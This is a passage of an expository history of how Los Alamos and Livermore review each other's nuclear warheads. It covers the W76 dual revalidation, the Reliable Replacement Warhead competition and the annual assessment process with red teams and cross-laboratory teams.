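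Both teams expect the pump to work, and their best estimates are the same, but they disagree about how much they know. This disagreement is useful because it gives them something specific to investigate. The first team may have counted two independent sources of error, of 6 and 8 units. Independent errors seldom all push the same way, so engineers often combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives 10. The second team may have counted the same two errors and a third, of about 23 units, that the first team left out, for a total of about 25.

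The teams can now ask whether the third error is real, and perhaps do an experiment to find out. If it is real, the first team was overconfident; otherwise, the second team might have had the pump rebuilt for no reason. A team working alone would have produced only one ratio and had much less reason to question it.

Two teams can also get different ratios from arithmetic alone. If the second team had added the errors of 6 and 8, it would have had an uncertainty of 14 and a ratio of about 2.1, even if it knew nothing that the first team didn't. GAO found that the two laboratories did calculate and combine uncertainties differently, and Livermore officials admitted that their way of combining them had limited scientific support. NNSA replied that the differences were part of the reason for having two laboratories, but GAO wanted the laboratories to understand the differences and, if necessary,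 reconcile them. NNSA had a good argument for keeping different physics, but different arithmetic is much harder to defend because it makes it difficult to tell when the physics differs.

The 2003 paper stated that the margin must "significantly" exceed the uncertainty but did not define "significantly", so the laboratories had no agreed rule for deciding whether a ratio of 1.2 was good enough. NNSA's scientific advisers also pointed out that the method works only if the experts have identified every critical way the weapon could fail. If they leave one out, nobody calculates a ratio for it, and the other ratios may still look excellent.

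### Two teams examine the W76

The W76 entered the stockpile in 1978. In 2005 it accounted for about 1,500 of the country's 5,000 active warheads, more than any other type, according to Broad's New York Times article *A Fierce Debate on Atom Bombs From Cold War* (2005). A fault common to all W76s would have affected a large part of the American nuclear force. Experts began to debate the warhead almost as soon as testing stopped, and by 1995 the Navy and the weapons laboratories had started a formal joint effort.

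The laboratories reviewed the W76 in a process they called dual revalidation. One team came from Livermore and the Sandia branch next to it, the other from Los Alamos and Sandia in Albuquerque. Each team had to study the design, the record of nuclear tests and the results of surveillance, in which technicians remove a few warheads of each type from the stockpile every year and examine them. Each then had to judge whether the W76 could still meet its military requirements and which parts needed modifying or upgrading.

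Livermore's scientists had to make their own assessment of the warhead, rather than question its designers after a presentation as in an ordinary peer review. They could therefore find a problem that Los Alamos would not have mentioned in a presentation. The Los Alamos team was reviewing its own laboratory's design about twenty years later, with far better computers, and knew that a rival was examining the same warhead.

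As in the Cold War competitions, both teams drew mainly on Albuquerque for component specialists, and everyone had to use the same test record. Livermore also had an interest in the outcome, because both design laboratories had been working since April 1995 on possible replacements for the Navy's submarine warheads, and a damaging report on the W76 would have strengthened the case for building one.

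The two teams' detailed findings are not public. Everet Beckner, who was in charge of the stockpile at NNSA in 2005, told Broad that the joint review had found that the W76 "looks like a pretty good weapon." The teams' work helped the government plan the W76 life-extension programme, although the Navy office responsible for the missiles had considerable say in what the programme included. By 2005 the government planned to refurbish the warheads between 2007 and 2017 for more than $2 billion, adding 30 years to their lives. The plan included new electronics, batteries, cables and conventional explosives.

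The National Academies committee called the W76 review the first intensive peer review of a weapon after the moratorium began, and credited it with helping to set the steps for later life-extension programmes. The committee did not report which team found what, so the review does not directly show whether Livermore was the sharper reviewer. But Livermore had access to the evidence and a motive to condemn the warhead, so its participation makes the favourable result more convincing than the same verdict from Los Alamos alone.

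### Why the laboratories did not repeat it

The National Academies committee dates the review to 1996 and 1997, but Agnew and colleagues, writing much closer to the event, say it lasted about three and a half years, possibly because they counted the preparation and the final reports. They calculated that at that pace the laboratories would need more than 30 years to review every type of warhead once. The review also occupied experienced designers whom other programmes badly needed, and each year fewer designers who had worked on a nuclear test remained.

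Even so, Agnew and colleagues reported broad agreement that the laboratories had learned a great deal, and asked for "a more efficient form of Dual Revalidation". The Department of Energy had a cheaper alternative called re-baselining, in which scientists build a computer model of a warhead that can reproduce the results of its past tests. The panel considered this too limited and thought it lacked true peer review. Scientists may learn a lot by rebuilding a model of their own warhead, but no outsider has to agree with their choices.

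The panel also worried about what laboratories gained or lost by reporting a problem. It feared that the yearly certification of the stockpile, now called the annual assessment, could decline into a "looking-good" exercise in which nobody asked hard questions. Reporting bad news also involved a small administrative obstacle. The laboratories had always reported that no nuclear test was needed, and the secrecy level of their documents suited that answer. A report that a test was necessary would have required a higher classification. The panel recommended classifying all future reports, whatever they concluded.

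The laboratories replaced dual revalidation with smaller and less formal reviews. The Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2002) had evidently not received the efficient version it had requested, as its last report still asked for stronger and better-documented review between laboratories. From 2008 the reviews included the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process (INWAP), in which each design laboratory makes its own assessment of the other's warheads.

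The change was reasonable, because a thorough review that reached each warhead only once every 30 years might catch an ageing problem decades too late. A lighter annual review is better at noticing recent changes, but its members are less likely to question an assumption that the original designers made and everyone has accepted since. Richard Morse, the W76's most persistent critic, thought the original designers had made a serious mistake.

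### Richard Morse's objection

Morse, a physicist, had directed work on advanced weapon concepts at Los Alamos and led a separate group that studied laser fusion. He left for the University of Arizona in 1976, returned in 1996 and helped with the W76 assessment. Morse applied methods from his fusion research to the warhead and concluded that its margins were too thin and that it would probably fail to deliver its full power. He said that officials had hidden the problem for decades. By his account, the laboratory soon "disinvited" him from the evaluation, and he moved to Sandia.

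He raised the matter again in 2003, as the government prepared to refurbish the W76. In March 2004 he led a group of critics at a secret meeting at Los Alamos with laboratory and federal officials, including Beckner. Broad counted four knowledgeable critics of the warhead, three of them former Los Alamos scientists and one still on the staff. Morse described the meeting as "a verbal mud-wrestling match" and said the officials would not be candid. Beckner said the meeting and later analyses left him with "high confidence" that the W76 was a good design and would work.

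The dispute became public that summer, when John Fleck reported it in the Albuquerque Journal. According to Lewis (2005), in *W-76, Nuclear Testing and the Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, Fleck's articles led to one letter defending the W76 and another from Morse against it. Officials denied any problem and pointed to the warhead's successful tests in Nevada. Other weapons scientists also defended the stockpile in general terms. Seymour Sack, who designed much of it, told an interviewer that the country had "a reliable stockpile" with a base of tests behind it. Nelson quotes this remark in an argument against replacing the existing warheads.

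The Nevada tests are good evidence that the W76 can work, but much weaker evidence that it would work every time. Morse had found in his fusion work that extremely small variations could matter. If the same was true of the warhead, the ones that worked in Nevada might not be representative of the rest. One new successful test would not have settled the question, since it would be consistent with a fairly high failure rate, but a failed test would have vindicated Morse at once.

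The Department of Energy's records of faults found in the stockpile seem to support the laboratories. Hafemeister reproduces a list with three faults in the nuclear parts of the W76. All three arose in production rather than in the design, and none required a major change. The W88 had five, four of which led to modifications or a redesign. However, the list includes only faults that the government had accepted, and the government had not accepted the fault that Morse alleged. Technicians who inspect unexploded warheads would probably not find a weakness that appears only during the explosion.

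Hafemeister also argued that planners can compensate for unreliable warheads by aiming more than one at a target. If each warhead has a probability R of working, and any warhead that works destroys the target, n warheads will destroy it with probability 1 − (1 − R)ⁿ. If R is 50 per cent, two warheads have a 75 per cent chance of destroying the target and three have about 88 per cent. The formula assumes that failures are independent. If the design had a 50 per cent chance of being faulty, so that either all the warheads worked or none did, three would still have only a 50 per cent chance. To guard against such a fault, planners would need a second type of warhead. Hafemeister noted that the other types in the stockpile could take over while the laboratories repaired the faulty one.

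The review in the 1990s settled which parts of the W76 the laboratories should replace and satisfied the government that the warhead met its requirements, but the argument over the size of the margin continued. During GAO's audit in 2004 and 2005, Los Alamos was only beginning to quantify the W76's margins and uncertainties under the new method. Its officials preferred not to calculate a single ratio for each item, partly because they feared that the Defense Department would think the method more formal than it was. Without published numbers, outsiders could only take Morse's or Beckner's word about the margin.

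Some evidence suggests that the physics was still unresolved. Days after the first newspaper reports, the director of Los Alamos scheduled a secret symposium on the "technical challenges" of understanding the process that Morse had said would go wrong. Beckner said of the W76, "This is the one we worry about the most," but denied that it had a fundamental flaw.

Morse had spent much of his career at Los Alamos, and the other critics Broad counted had worked there too, so he is an exception to the idea that the sharpest criticism comes from the rival laboratory. Maenchen had also criticised his own laboratory, over the X-ray laser, but the rival laboratory's measurements supported him. Livermore had spent years on the W76 and did not publicly support Morse, which is evidence against his case. It would be stronger evidence if Livermore's own assessment were public, because Beckner, who summarised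 the joint result, was also responsible for the warhead.

### Livermore takes over the W80

In 2001 the government gave Livermore the job of refurbishing the nuclear explosive package of the W80. This was the first time a laboratory had taken on the continuing evaluation of a warhead it had not designed. Livermore had to study the design thoroughly and build its own model of how the warhead worked before it could decide what to replace. Los Alamos, which had designed the W80, then reviewed Livermore's work several times. By 2005 responsibility for the warhead had passed to Livermore.

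The National Academies committee described the project as having something of both a peer review and a design competition, but being neither. Unlike a visiting reviewer, Livermore would have to deal with any fault it missed. It also had no reputation to protect in the original design. Los Alamos was in an unusual position because its reviewers knew the W80 better than Livermore, whose work they were checking. They could explain why the designers had made a particular choice, but they might also be inclined to defend it.

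Livermore used the new method on the W80. Its scientists told GAO that they had listed the ways the warhead might credibly fail and calculated the margin and uncertainty for each. They were willing to calculate a single ratio for one of the most important of these failures, and said the results had increased their confidence in the warhead. Los Alamos was organising its analysis of the W76 around a series of points in the explosion at which the weapon must meet certain conditions. In 2004, NNSA's scientific advisers had recommended a common list, which would have made the two analyses easier to compare, but NNSA left it to the laboratories to act on the advice.

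### Testing policy since 1992

No treaty in force prevents the United States from testing underground. In 1999 the Senate declined to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, partly because senators doubted that the laboratories could vouch for the warheads without tests, according to Nelson. Even under the treaty, a country could withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake. The moratorium has rested on a judgement, renewed each year, that no test is necessary. A National Academy of Sciences panel that reported in 2002 repeatedly asked weapon designers in classified briefings whether they needed a test to resolve the problem under discussion. They always said no, according to Hafemeister.

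In 2002 the government would have needed two to three years to prepare a nuclear test if a president had ordered one. Foster's panel wanted to reduce this to between three months and a year, so that a president could realistically choose to test if a serious fault appeared.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department is responsible for nuclear tests, said in a television interview that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Los Alamos and Livermore have carried out experiments without nuclear explosions throughout the moratorium, so the tests Wright described would not give them a new way to settle a disagreement about a warhead.

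## The Reliable Replacement Warhead competition

Late in 2004 Congress gave NNSA $9 million it had not requested, for a programme called the Reliable Replacement Warhead. The report on the bill described it in a single phrase, as a way to improve the "reliability, longevity, and certifiability" of existing weapons. Within a year Los Alamos and Livermore were competing to design a new warhead for the Navy's Trident missile. Each also reviewed the other's design. Livermore had some interest in finding fault with the W76 in the 1990s, but this time each lab was reviewing its rival for the same job.

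### What officials asked for

Supporters of a new warhead argued that life-extension programmes could not go on for ever. Cold War designers had fitted as much yield as possible into little weight. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (2009) quotes Linton Brooks, then the head of NNSA, as saying that this put the warheads "very close to performance cliffs", so that a small change might matter a great deal. Each refurbishment brought small changes because factories closed and materials went off the market, and Brooks expected doubts to grow as the changes accumulated. By 2005 each missile carried fewer warheads, so each warhead could be heavier. Designers could use the extra weight for a larger performance margin, a safer explosive and parts that were easier to make. The first replacement would have the yield of the W76 and the weight of the heavier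 W88.

Congress listed dozens of goals, including lower costs, fewer hazardous materials and a smaller stockpile. The new warhead also had to enter service without a nuclear test. In November 2005, six months after the competition began, House and Senate negotiators wrote that any new design must stay within "the design parameters validated by past nuclear tests". David Hobson, the Ohio congressman who did most to start the programme, saw it as a bargain in which the laboratories would get a new warhead and the government would shrink the factories and sites that made the old ones. He later warned the Energy Secretary that there was "no deal" without serious consolidation.

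The Nuclear Weapons Council set the terms of the competition and gave a project group 18 months to run it. The Navy, as the customer, chaired the group, which first met in May 2005. According to NNSA, the Defense Department had asked for a competition rather than a collaboration. The weapons laboratories had representatives on the group that would assess their own designs, although the group did not take votes.

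### Two designs and two reviews

Each laboratory worked with the same Sandia partner as in the Cold War competitions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rival U.S. Labs in Arms Race to Build Safer Nuclear Bomb*, each team had about twenty physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers, and a few hundred other experts helped part-time.

By February 2006 both teams were fully confident that their designs would meet the military requirements and would not need a nuclear test. In March each submitted a proposal of more than 1,000 pages and released its design to the other team. Levine (2006) reported in *Dazed and Confused by RRW, Part 4* that the laboratories held peer reviews in May. By August both teams were revising their designs in response to the reviews and to comments from the project group.

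According to the National Academies committee, each team criticised the other's design in a large meeting, in front of the designers, their managers, and staff from the Defense Department and NNSA. The committee reported that these reviews led to "substantive improvements to both designs".

This is good evidence that a rival can see what a laboratory's own staff miss, because both teams had declared themselves fully confident only a few months earlier. The evidence would be stronger if the committee had described the improvements. Some may have refined a sound design without correcting a mistake, and in-house reviewers might have found others if given more time.

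Joseph Martz, who led the Los Alamos team, told the Los Angeles Times that its warhead was "better without a doubt". Goodwin, by then in charge of Livermore's weapons programme, thought his laboratory had "done the better job". Los Alamos took defence officials into a virtual-reality room where they could walk around an image of its warhead, and Livermore gave its visitors physical models to hold.

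### The choice of Livermore

On 30 November 2006 the Council decided that the United States could maintain its stockpile with replacement warheads and without nuclear tests. Officials expected to choose a design within weeks, but by January they were considering a combination of the two laboratories' designs, according to *Future of US nuclear weapons a tangle of visions, science, and money* (Physics Today, 2007). Senior people from both laboratories met to discuss a joint effort but did not agree on one. *New nuke plans are up in the air* (Vartabedian, 2007) reported that leading experts feared a bureaucratic compromise would make the weapon less effective. A hybrid would have spared both laboratories a defeat, but it would have been a third design that neither team had reviewed as a whole.

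NNSA announced on 2 March 2007 that Livermore had won. Thomas D'Agostino, the agency's acting head, said that both designs met every requirement but that officials had more confidence in certifying Livermore's without a test. He told Physics Today that Livermore's design had a "robust test pedigree" and was closer to past test data, which he called "the gold standard" (*LLNL gets RRW*, 2007).

Public accounts compare the two designs only in general terms. Hafemeister called the Livermore design more cautious and said it had already undergone testing, while the Los Alamos design was more creative but had not undergone a nuclear test. World Politics Review's *Administration Moves Forward With Controversial New Nuclear Warhead* traced the Livermore proposal to a device that was tested underground in the 1980s but never entered the stockpile. In the Los Angeles Times' *Livermore is picked to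 build new H-bomb*, D'Agostino said that research on parts of the Los Alamos design would continue and that Livermore might use them.

In 2007 Livermore won with a design close to one it had already tested, while Los Alamos proposed a bolder design that could not be checked with a nuclear test. This reversed the roles the laboratories had played over Polaris. NNSA's choice was reasonable given the rule Congress had set, but the same rule would count against almost any new idea about the nuclear explosive package.

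### Outside reviewers and critics

The House Appropriations Committee had asked the JASON advisers to examine the designs and the idea of certifying a new warhead without a test. JASON reported in the autumn of 2007 that "certification is not yet assured". Its unclassified summary, published in Arms Control Wonk's *JASON Questions RRW* (2007), recommended new experiments, better computer tools and a clearer understanding of how their results related to the old test data. The tests of the 1980s could not answer every question about a warhead with new manufacturing processes and security features. JASON wanted to be sure that the new processes would not harm the warhead's performance, and thought scientists still had a lot to learn about how the security features would work.

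JASON, which unlike the two laboratories had not entered a design, also recommended a peer review team with a broad membership and the authority to set the designers formal tests, either calculations or experiments. It also wanted an independent organisation to check periodically that the reviews were effective.

NNSA presented the report as confirmation that it was proceeding on sound scientific principles, and D'Agostino was pleased that the panel thought "we are on the right track". Hobson and Peter Visclosky, the Indiana Democrat who had succeeded him as chairman of the subcommittee that funded the programme, said that the report raised serious questions. The summary partly supports both views, since it lists a great deal of unfinished work without saying that the work would fail. *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution*, an analysis by the Federation of American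 Scientists, an arms control group, also found many hints of unsolved problems in the summary.

Other critics opposed a new warhead from either laboratory. Drell, who had led the 1990 panel on warhead safety, doubted that any general or president would rely on a new, untested weapon. He said of people who expected new warheads without new tests, "I don't know what they are smoking." Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of Livermore, thought that if the United States tested again, Russia, China, India and Pakistan probably would too, and would learn more from testing than the United States would. The 2002 National Academy of Sciences panel had already concluded that, without testing, the laboratories could maintain the old warheads but could not certify new nuclear designs unless the government accepted much less confidence in them.

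Brooks replied that keeping the existing warheads was more likely to cause a problem, and that people overstated how thoroughly the laboratories had tested them. He had a fair point about the testing, but the case for haste weakened in November 2006, when a study found that the plutonium cores of most warheads would last at least 85 to 100 years, up from NNSA's previous estimate of 45 to 60.

Robert Civiak, a physicist who had examined the weapons budget for the White House, suspected that the laboratories mainly wanted work. Levine repeated a joke that the programme's initials stood for "Reliably Recurring Work". In *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, written for a group that monitors Livermore, Civiak (2006) warned that Congress's limits on new designs would mean little if the laboratories were "the performers, the judge, and the jury". The requirements and test records were secret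 and highly technical, so the laboratories would decide what the limits allowed.

The competition could not resolve this objection. Each laboratory had a strong incentive to find faults in the other's warhead, which could help show which design was better, but both would gain if the country decided to build one.

### Cancellation

The Bush administration requested $88.8 million for NNSA's work on the warhead in fiscal year 2008. Visclosky's subcommittee provided none of it. He objected that officials had thought a great deal about which design should win but little about why the country needed new warheads. The full Appropriations Committee wanted a nuclear strategy first, then a stockpile to suit it, and then a long-term spending plan. It was also troubled that the United States would be building new warheads while asking other countries to give up their nuclear ambitions.

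Congress removed the programme's funding in December 2007, and NNSA told the laboratories to stop technical work and document what they had done. Congress refused a smaller request the next year, and the Obama administration ended the programme in its budget for 2010. NNSA received about $70 million over the three years Congress funded it.

Congress's reasons for ending the programme's funding did not favour either laboratory's design. Livermore won the competition but never built a prototype, so nobody found out whether its warhead was practical to manufacture or whether Los Alamos's criticisms of it were justified. Los Alamos never had the chance to show that its more inventive design would work.

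### The National Academies' judgement

By 2015 the resentment had lasted about eight years. The National Academies committee blamed the way NNSA ran the reviews. It said that presenting the criticisms in such a large meeting, and somewhat early in the process, had caused "deep-seated negative feelings" at both laboratories and a lasting mistrust of NNSA. The cancellation made matters worse.

The committee concluded that the laboratories' technical experts had no opportunity to criticise one another's ideas through interlaboratory peer review, or to answer criticism among scientists and engineers, before they formally presented their final designs to NNSA and the military. That is hard to reconcile with the same report's description of each team reviewing the other's design and improving it.

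The two statements are consistent if the committee was objecting to the order of events. The teams did criticise each other, but apparently in front of the officials who would help choose the winner. They had no earlier, private round in which a designer could show that an objection was mistaken, or fix the problem, before the Navy heard about it. But the conclusion goes too far if read literally. The damage to the teams' reputations was harder to repair than their designs, but Levine's account from the time shows that they had several months after the May reviews to revise those designs.

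### When the reviewer is also a bidder

With only two bidders, whatever lowers the customer's opinion of one design helps the other. In an ordinary peer review, a Livermore physicist who noticed a weakness in the Los Alamos warhead would tell the designers, and they would look into it. In this competition, if he told them privately, they could fix the weakness and perhaps win. If he raised it in the meeting, officials would learn of the weakness before they heard of any fix. The designers also had less reason to be candid, because anything they admitted could become an argument for the other side.

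The way officials judged the designs increased the effect. The deciding question was how confident experts could be in a design without a test, so a reviewer only had to make officials less sure that the rival warhead would work, not show that it would fail. A design with less test data behind it was more exposed to that kind of doubt. No public source says that either team exaggerated. NNSA also had a reason to prefer Livermore's design regardless of what Livermore's reviewers said, because officials could see for themselves that it was closer to past tests. But Los Alamos had grounds to wonder whether the reviewers had exaggerated, and no experiment could settle the question.

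A rival's findings can be useful despite this conflict of interest. Designers can check a reported calculation error whatever the reviewer's motive, and a reviewer who wants to win will look very hard for errors. The motive is more likely to distort how serious a reviewer says a problem is and whom he tells first. That would explain how the same reviews could improve both designs and leave lasting resentment. Laboratory directors say that the later annual reviews work well partly because they have no winner or loser.

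### What the competition achieved

The National Academies committee still thought that the competition had done some good by motivating the weapons designers and producing unique designs. Martz said in 2006 that his staff worked nights and weekends and that he had to tell them to go home. Younger scientists on the teams learned design from people who had done it during the Cold War. Officials could also choose between a cautious warhead and an inventive one, which they probably could not have done with a proposal from a single laboratory.

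Life-extension programmes give designers less of this practice, since they keep the nuclear explosive package as close to the original as possible. However, an American Association for the Advancement of Science study of the replacement-warhead programme noted that refurbishing a warhead uses many of the same tools and disciplines as designing one. The study also forecast that replacement warheads would add to costs in the near term, and concluded that it was unclear when, or whether, they would save money.

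The committee worried more about skills than savings. It expected that within about a decade nobody at Los Alamos or Livermore would have hands-on experience of designing or testing a nuclear weapon. Senior staff from both laboratories told the committee they supported true design competitions, provided that NNSA managed them constructively and the teams did more than paper studies. The staff had an obvious interest in more design work, but their laboratories had resented the last competition because of how NNSA ran it, not because they opposed competing.

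### How the committee would run another one

The committee called the Reliable Replacement Warhead "not the right model" for future work. It recommended that NNSA put the requirements, objectives and criteria for choosing a winner in writing before any work begins. It also wanted the laboratories to review each other's designs and answer criticism from scientists and engineers before anyone formally presented the results to stakeholders outside NNSA. It expected these changes to cost nothing.

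Written criteria for choosing between the designs would probably have helped in 2005. The teams had the Council's terms of reference and a long list of goals from Congress, but if both designs met every requirement, as D'Agostino said, the choice depended on how much weight officials gave to each one. Los Alamos had some warning, since Congress had said that designs must stay within limits that past tests had validated. The teams knew from this rule what would disqualify a design, but not that the qualifying design closer to past tests would win.

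Holding the scientific argument earlier deals with the public embarrassment, but the committee's recommendation is weaker than the conclusion that led to it. The committee had complained that scientists could not settle criticisms before the designs went to NNSA and the military. Its recommendation protects them only from an audience outside NNSA, so NNSA, which the laboratories had come to mistrust and which helped choose the winner, could still be present.

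The reviewers would also still be bidders, since nobody outside the two laboratories is fully qualified to review a nuclear explosive package. A private round could even create a new problem if the laboratories agreed to go easy on each other and officials never heard about a serious disagreement. JASON's proposals would help with both problems. Reviewers would gain less from raising vague doubts if they had to turn each one into a specific calculation or experiment, and an independent organisation could notice if the reviews had become too lenient.

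The committee also wanted competitions to end with a prototype. According to Physics Today's *Academies urge new weapons designs*, it stressed that the prototypes should not lead to new warheads in the stockpile, though the magazine noted that people might still worry that they would. The laboratories would have less to gain from disparaging each other's work if no production order depended on the result. A prototype would show whether the factories could make a warhead, which neither team had the chance to find out. It could not show how the warhead would perform in a nuclear explosion.

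## The yearly cross-check of the stockpile

In October 2009 Congress repealed the section of law on the Reliable Replacement Warhead. The same defence authorisation act allowed NNSA to set up teams at each laboratory to assess the other laboratories' warheads, as Shalles (2020) explains in *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*. Los Alamos and Livermore had started doing this the year before. The teams are not competing for a contract, and their findings go into the annual assessment, the judgement the law requires on whether each warhead type is safe, reliable and effective.

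A laboratory certifies a warhead once, when it establishes that the design meets its military specifications. Officials told GAO, which described the process in 2007, that the warhead then stays certified until someone decertifies or retires it. The yearly assessment checks whether the warhead still meets the standards it met when it was certified, but does not certify it again.

### From a presidential order to a statute

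President Clinton ordered the first annual reports on 11 August 1995, when he announced that the United States would negotiate a treaty banning nuclear tests. He attached six conditions, or safeguards, to the treaty. Under the last, the President would be prepared to leave the treaty if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy told him that they no longer had high confidence in a warhead type they considered critical. The Secretaries would take advice from the Nuclear Weapons Council, the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command, the military command responsible for using the weapons. The annual reports gave all these officials an occasion to say whether they were still confident. The Council's staff committee issued a procedure for the reports in 1996, and the Council updated it in 1997.

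Congress first required the reports by law in December 2002, in the authorisation act for fiscal year 2003. It also added the red team, a group with members from all three laboratories that challenges a director's assessment. The 2009 act permitted "dual validation teams". The laboratories' version is INWAP, which the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore had already set up with NNSA. Since fiscal year 2014, the directors have also had to summarise their significant finding investigations, which cover manufacturing defects, design faults and signs of ageing that might affect a warhead.

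The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) moved the laws on the stockpile from title 50 of the U.S. Code to title 10. The rules for the annual assessment, formerly section 2525 of title 50, are now section 6117 of title 10, *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*. The move did not change the rules for either kind of team, which match the Government Publishing Office's official text of the old section.

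Congress requires the head of each laboratory to establish a red team with experts from both of the other laboratories. It permits, but does not require, the NNSA Administrator to establish dual validation teams. Members of a dual validation team must be weapons experts from the laboratory that is not responsible for the warhead. They must have access to all the surveillance and underground test data, make their own calculations and pursue their own experiments.

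The Administrator could therefore choose not to set up dual validation teams without breaking the law. The directors must summarise a team's evaluation only if one is carried out. The statute permits an independent review of each weapon but does not require one, although the National Academies committee wrote that both the law and NNSA's directives prescribe it. NNSA's directives may require one.

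Congress expects the laboratories to check each other. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code requires NNSA's yearly stockpile plan to explain how each laboratory will get "full and complete access to all weapons data" so that peer review can support the annual assessment. But Congress requires only red teams as reviewers, so the most demanding part of the present system is optional. The laboratories told GAO that red teams had no budgets of their own and could not run experiments or gather data.

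### One assessment at Los Alamos

Shalles, writing at Los Alamos, describes the laboratory's calendar as of 2020. In January, NNSA sends the director a letter listing the minimum contents of each report and a plan giving the due dates. When GAO examined the process, NNSA also used its letters to warn the laboratories not to turn the reports into "advocacy platforms" for particular upgrades or facilities.

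In February the director formally appoints the red team. Warhead managers at Los Alamos and Sandia then draft a joint report on each of the four weapon types Los Alamos is responsible for, the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. The managers summarise the year's inspections, flight tests, simulations and safety studies, describe unresolved problems, and state whether the warhead needs a nuclear test to remain certified. Nobody does calculations or experiments specially for these reports.

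Each report goes through three main drafts. Managers at Los Alamos review the first in mid-March. The second goes to more senior managers there in late April, and also to NNSA, Livermore, Sandia and the joint military and civilian group that manages each weapon. Los Alamos's deputy directors review the third in early July, and Los Alamos and Sandia issue the final version together at the end of July.

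Livermore's comments on the April draft are a fairly weak check. Shalles writes that producing these reports does not involve interlaboratory peer review as such, although the reports summarise any such reviews from the past year. A Livermore physicist who reads the draft can point out unclear or outdated passages, but will probably not notice that a number comes from a faulty calculation unless he has done a calculation of his own.

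In June Strategic Command holds its own meeting, which lasts about a week. A panel of retired weapons experts hears from the laboratories, the Navy, the Air Force and NNSA, and then advises the commander, who writes a separate letter by 1 December. The National Academies committee thought this panel did not go deep enough to count as true peer review, but noted that it had previously identified areas where the laboratories needed more research or closer surveillance.

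In August, the red team submits its written report to the Los Alamos director, and four Livermore teams, one for each warhead type, present their assessments. The director also receives briefings from the laboratory's own warhead managers and can order technical reviews of particular problems. In *Developing the Annual Assessment*, Wallace (2018) wrote as director that he had heard from his red team and Livermore's teams that summer and signed the letter with confidence.

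The Los Alamos director signs a letter by 30 September to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense and the chair of the Nuclear Weapons Council. The director must state whether the country needs a nuclear test to resolve a problem, which tests might be useful even if not necessary, and how ready the country is to carry them out. The director must also judge whether the scientific tools and the factories' methods are adequate, and summarise what the red team and the Livermore teams found. Livermore's director writes a letter on Livermore's warheads, and Sandia's director writes one on the non-nuclear components. James Peery signed Sandia's letter in September 2023, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Yearlong evaluation process verifies weapons’ reliability* (2023).

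Wallace wrote that nobody can change the specifics of the letter after Los Alamos issues it. This matches the statute, which requires the two Secretaries to send every letter to the President "without change" but lets them add comments and conclusions. Their package is due by 1 February, and the President must forward it to Congress by 15 March. If he does not, the directors and the commander must brief the defence committees by 30 March. The whole package is classified.

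A cycle takes about 14 months, which is too slow for an emergency. Officials told GAO that if a weapon suddenly needed a nuclear test, they would inform the Secretaries and the President at once, outside the annual process. They would first consider replacing components, refurbishing or retiring some of the weapons, or relaxing a military requirement.

### How a Livermore team works

A Livermore team works for the Los Alamos director. According to the National Academies committee, the director specifies the issues to assess and the team reports directly to the director. Los Alamos teams do the same for Livermore's director. The teams concentrate on nuclear performance but may also look at materials, chemistry, metallurgy or engineering.

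The Livermore team has the records of past nuclear tests but uses its own computer model of the warhead and its own simulation tools. It must first confirm that the model can reproduce the results of those tests. It can then simulate the warhead as it is now and compare the result with the military requirements.

The committee wanted a second model because no simulation copies reality perfectly. Programmers make many choices when they turn a physical theory into a computer program, and often several choices are defensible. A surprising result may come from one of these choices rather than from the warhead, and a second model built on different choices can help show whether it does.

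Comparisons of this kind have helped with plutonium. In the years before 2015, the two laboratories examined where each one's model of the metal did and did not fit the data, and they resolved some long-standing disagreements. The committee reported that they reached a deeper joint understanding, which reduced the uncertainty in their simulations. However, because the two models now have more in common, future agreement between them about plutonium will be slightly weaker evidence.

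Laboratory officials told GAO that red team members could interview any employee without notifying managers first, so they might learn of an engineer's doubts that never reached the official report. Some members were retired, which officials thought made them more independent. Retired designers don't have to worry about promotion, though they may feel protective of warheads they worked on. Unlike a Livermore team, a red team cannot run its own simulation to check a doubtful number.

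The red team must also challenge the Livermore team's evaluation. At the time of GAO's review, Los Alamos shared the red team's findings only with its director and senior weapons managers, while Livermore and Sandia shared theirs more widely with staff. Limiting the audience may make it easier for the red team to be blunt, but it may also keep the findings from the engineers who could learn most from them.

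### The written report comes after the letter

The Livermore teams report to Los Alamos twice before presenting their conclusions in August. In April they give a preliminary report to the technical staff responsible for the warhead, and in July they report to the deputy director for weapons. Los Alamos designers can then explain any misunderstanding behind an objection before it reaches the director. The two laboratories had no such private round in the competition of 2005 to 2007.

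The drawback of this schedule is that the teams deliver their written reports in December, more than two months after the director has signed the letter summarising their work. The director therefore relies mainly on a briefing, and people at the same briefing can come away with different ideas of how serious a problem is. Similarly, Woodruff told Nitze his doubts about the X-ray laser in person in 1985 and left nothing in writing, so there was little to show later what Nitze had heard.

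A Livermore team might also change its mind between August and December, perhaps after another simulation. By then the letter is with the Secretaries, and Shalles's calendar includes no step for amending it.

Congress requires the directors' letters by 1 December, so a director could legally wait two more months. But the Nuclear Weapons Council would then have only two months to prepare the package for the President. In the 2005 cycle its staff took five months, from the end of September to the end of February, and the package is now due a month earlier.

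Having the reviewers write something sooner would be easier. Each Livermore team already knows enough in August to brief the director, so it could probably produce a signed page of findings by mid-September and leave the full report until December.

The delay does little harm in most years. Warheads age slowly, and a report that arrives in December is available when the next cycle begins in January. The delay would matter most in a year when Livermore and Los Alamos disagreed seriously, because the director would have summarised Livermore's case for the President before Livermore had set it out in full.

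### The reviewed director receives the review

It makes sense for the Livermore teams to report to the Los Alamos director, who has to sign a judgement the President may rely on and can assign people to a problem the same day. If the teams reported to NNSA instead, Los Alamos designers would have to defend themselves to the agency that pays for their work, as they did during the competition.

The director also has a lot of control, helping decide what the Livermore teams look at and then describing their findings to everyone else. The statute requires a summary and discussion of the red team's findings and recommendations, but only "a concise summary of the results" for the Livermore teams. A director could reduce a serious objection from a Livermore team to a mild sentence and still comply.

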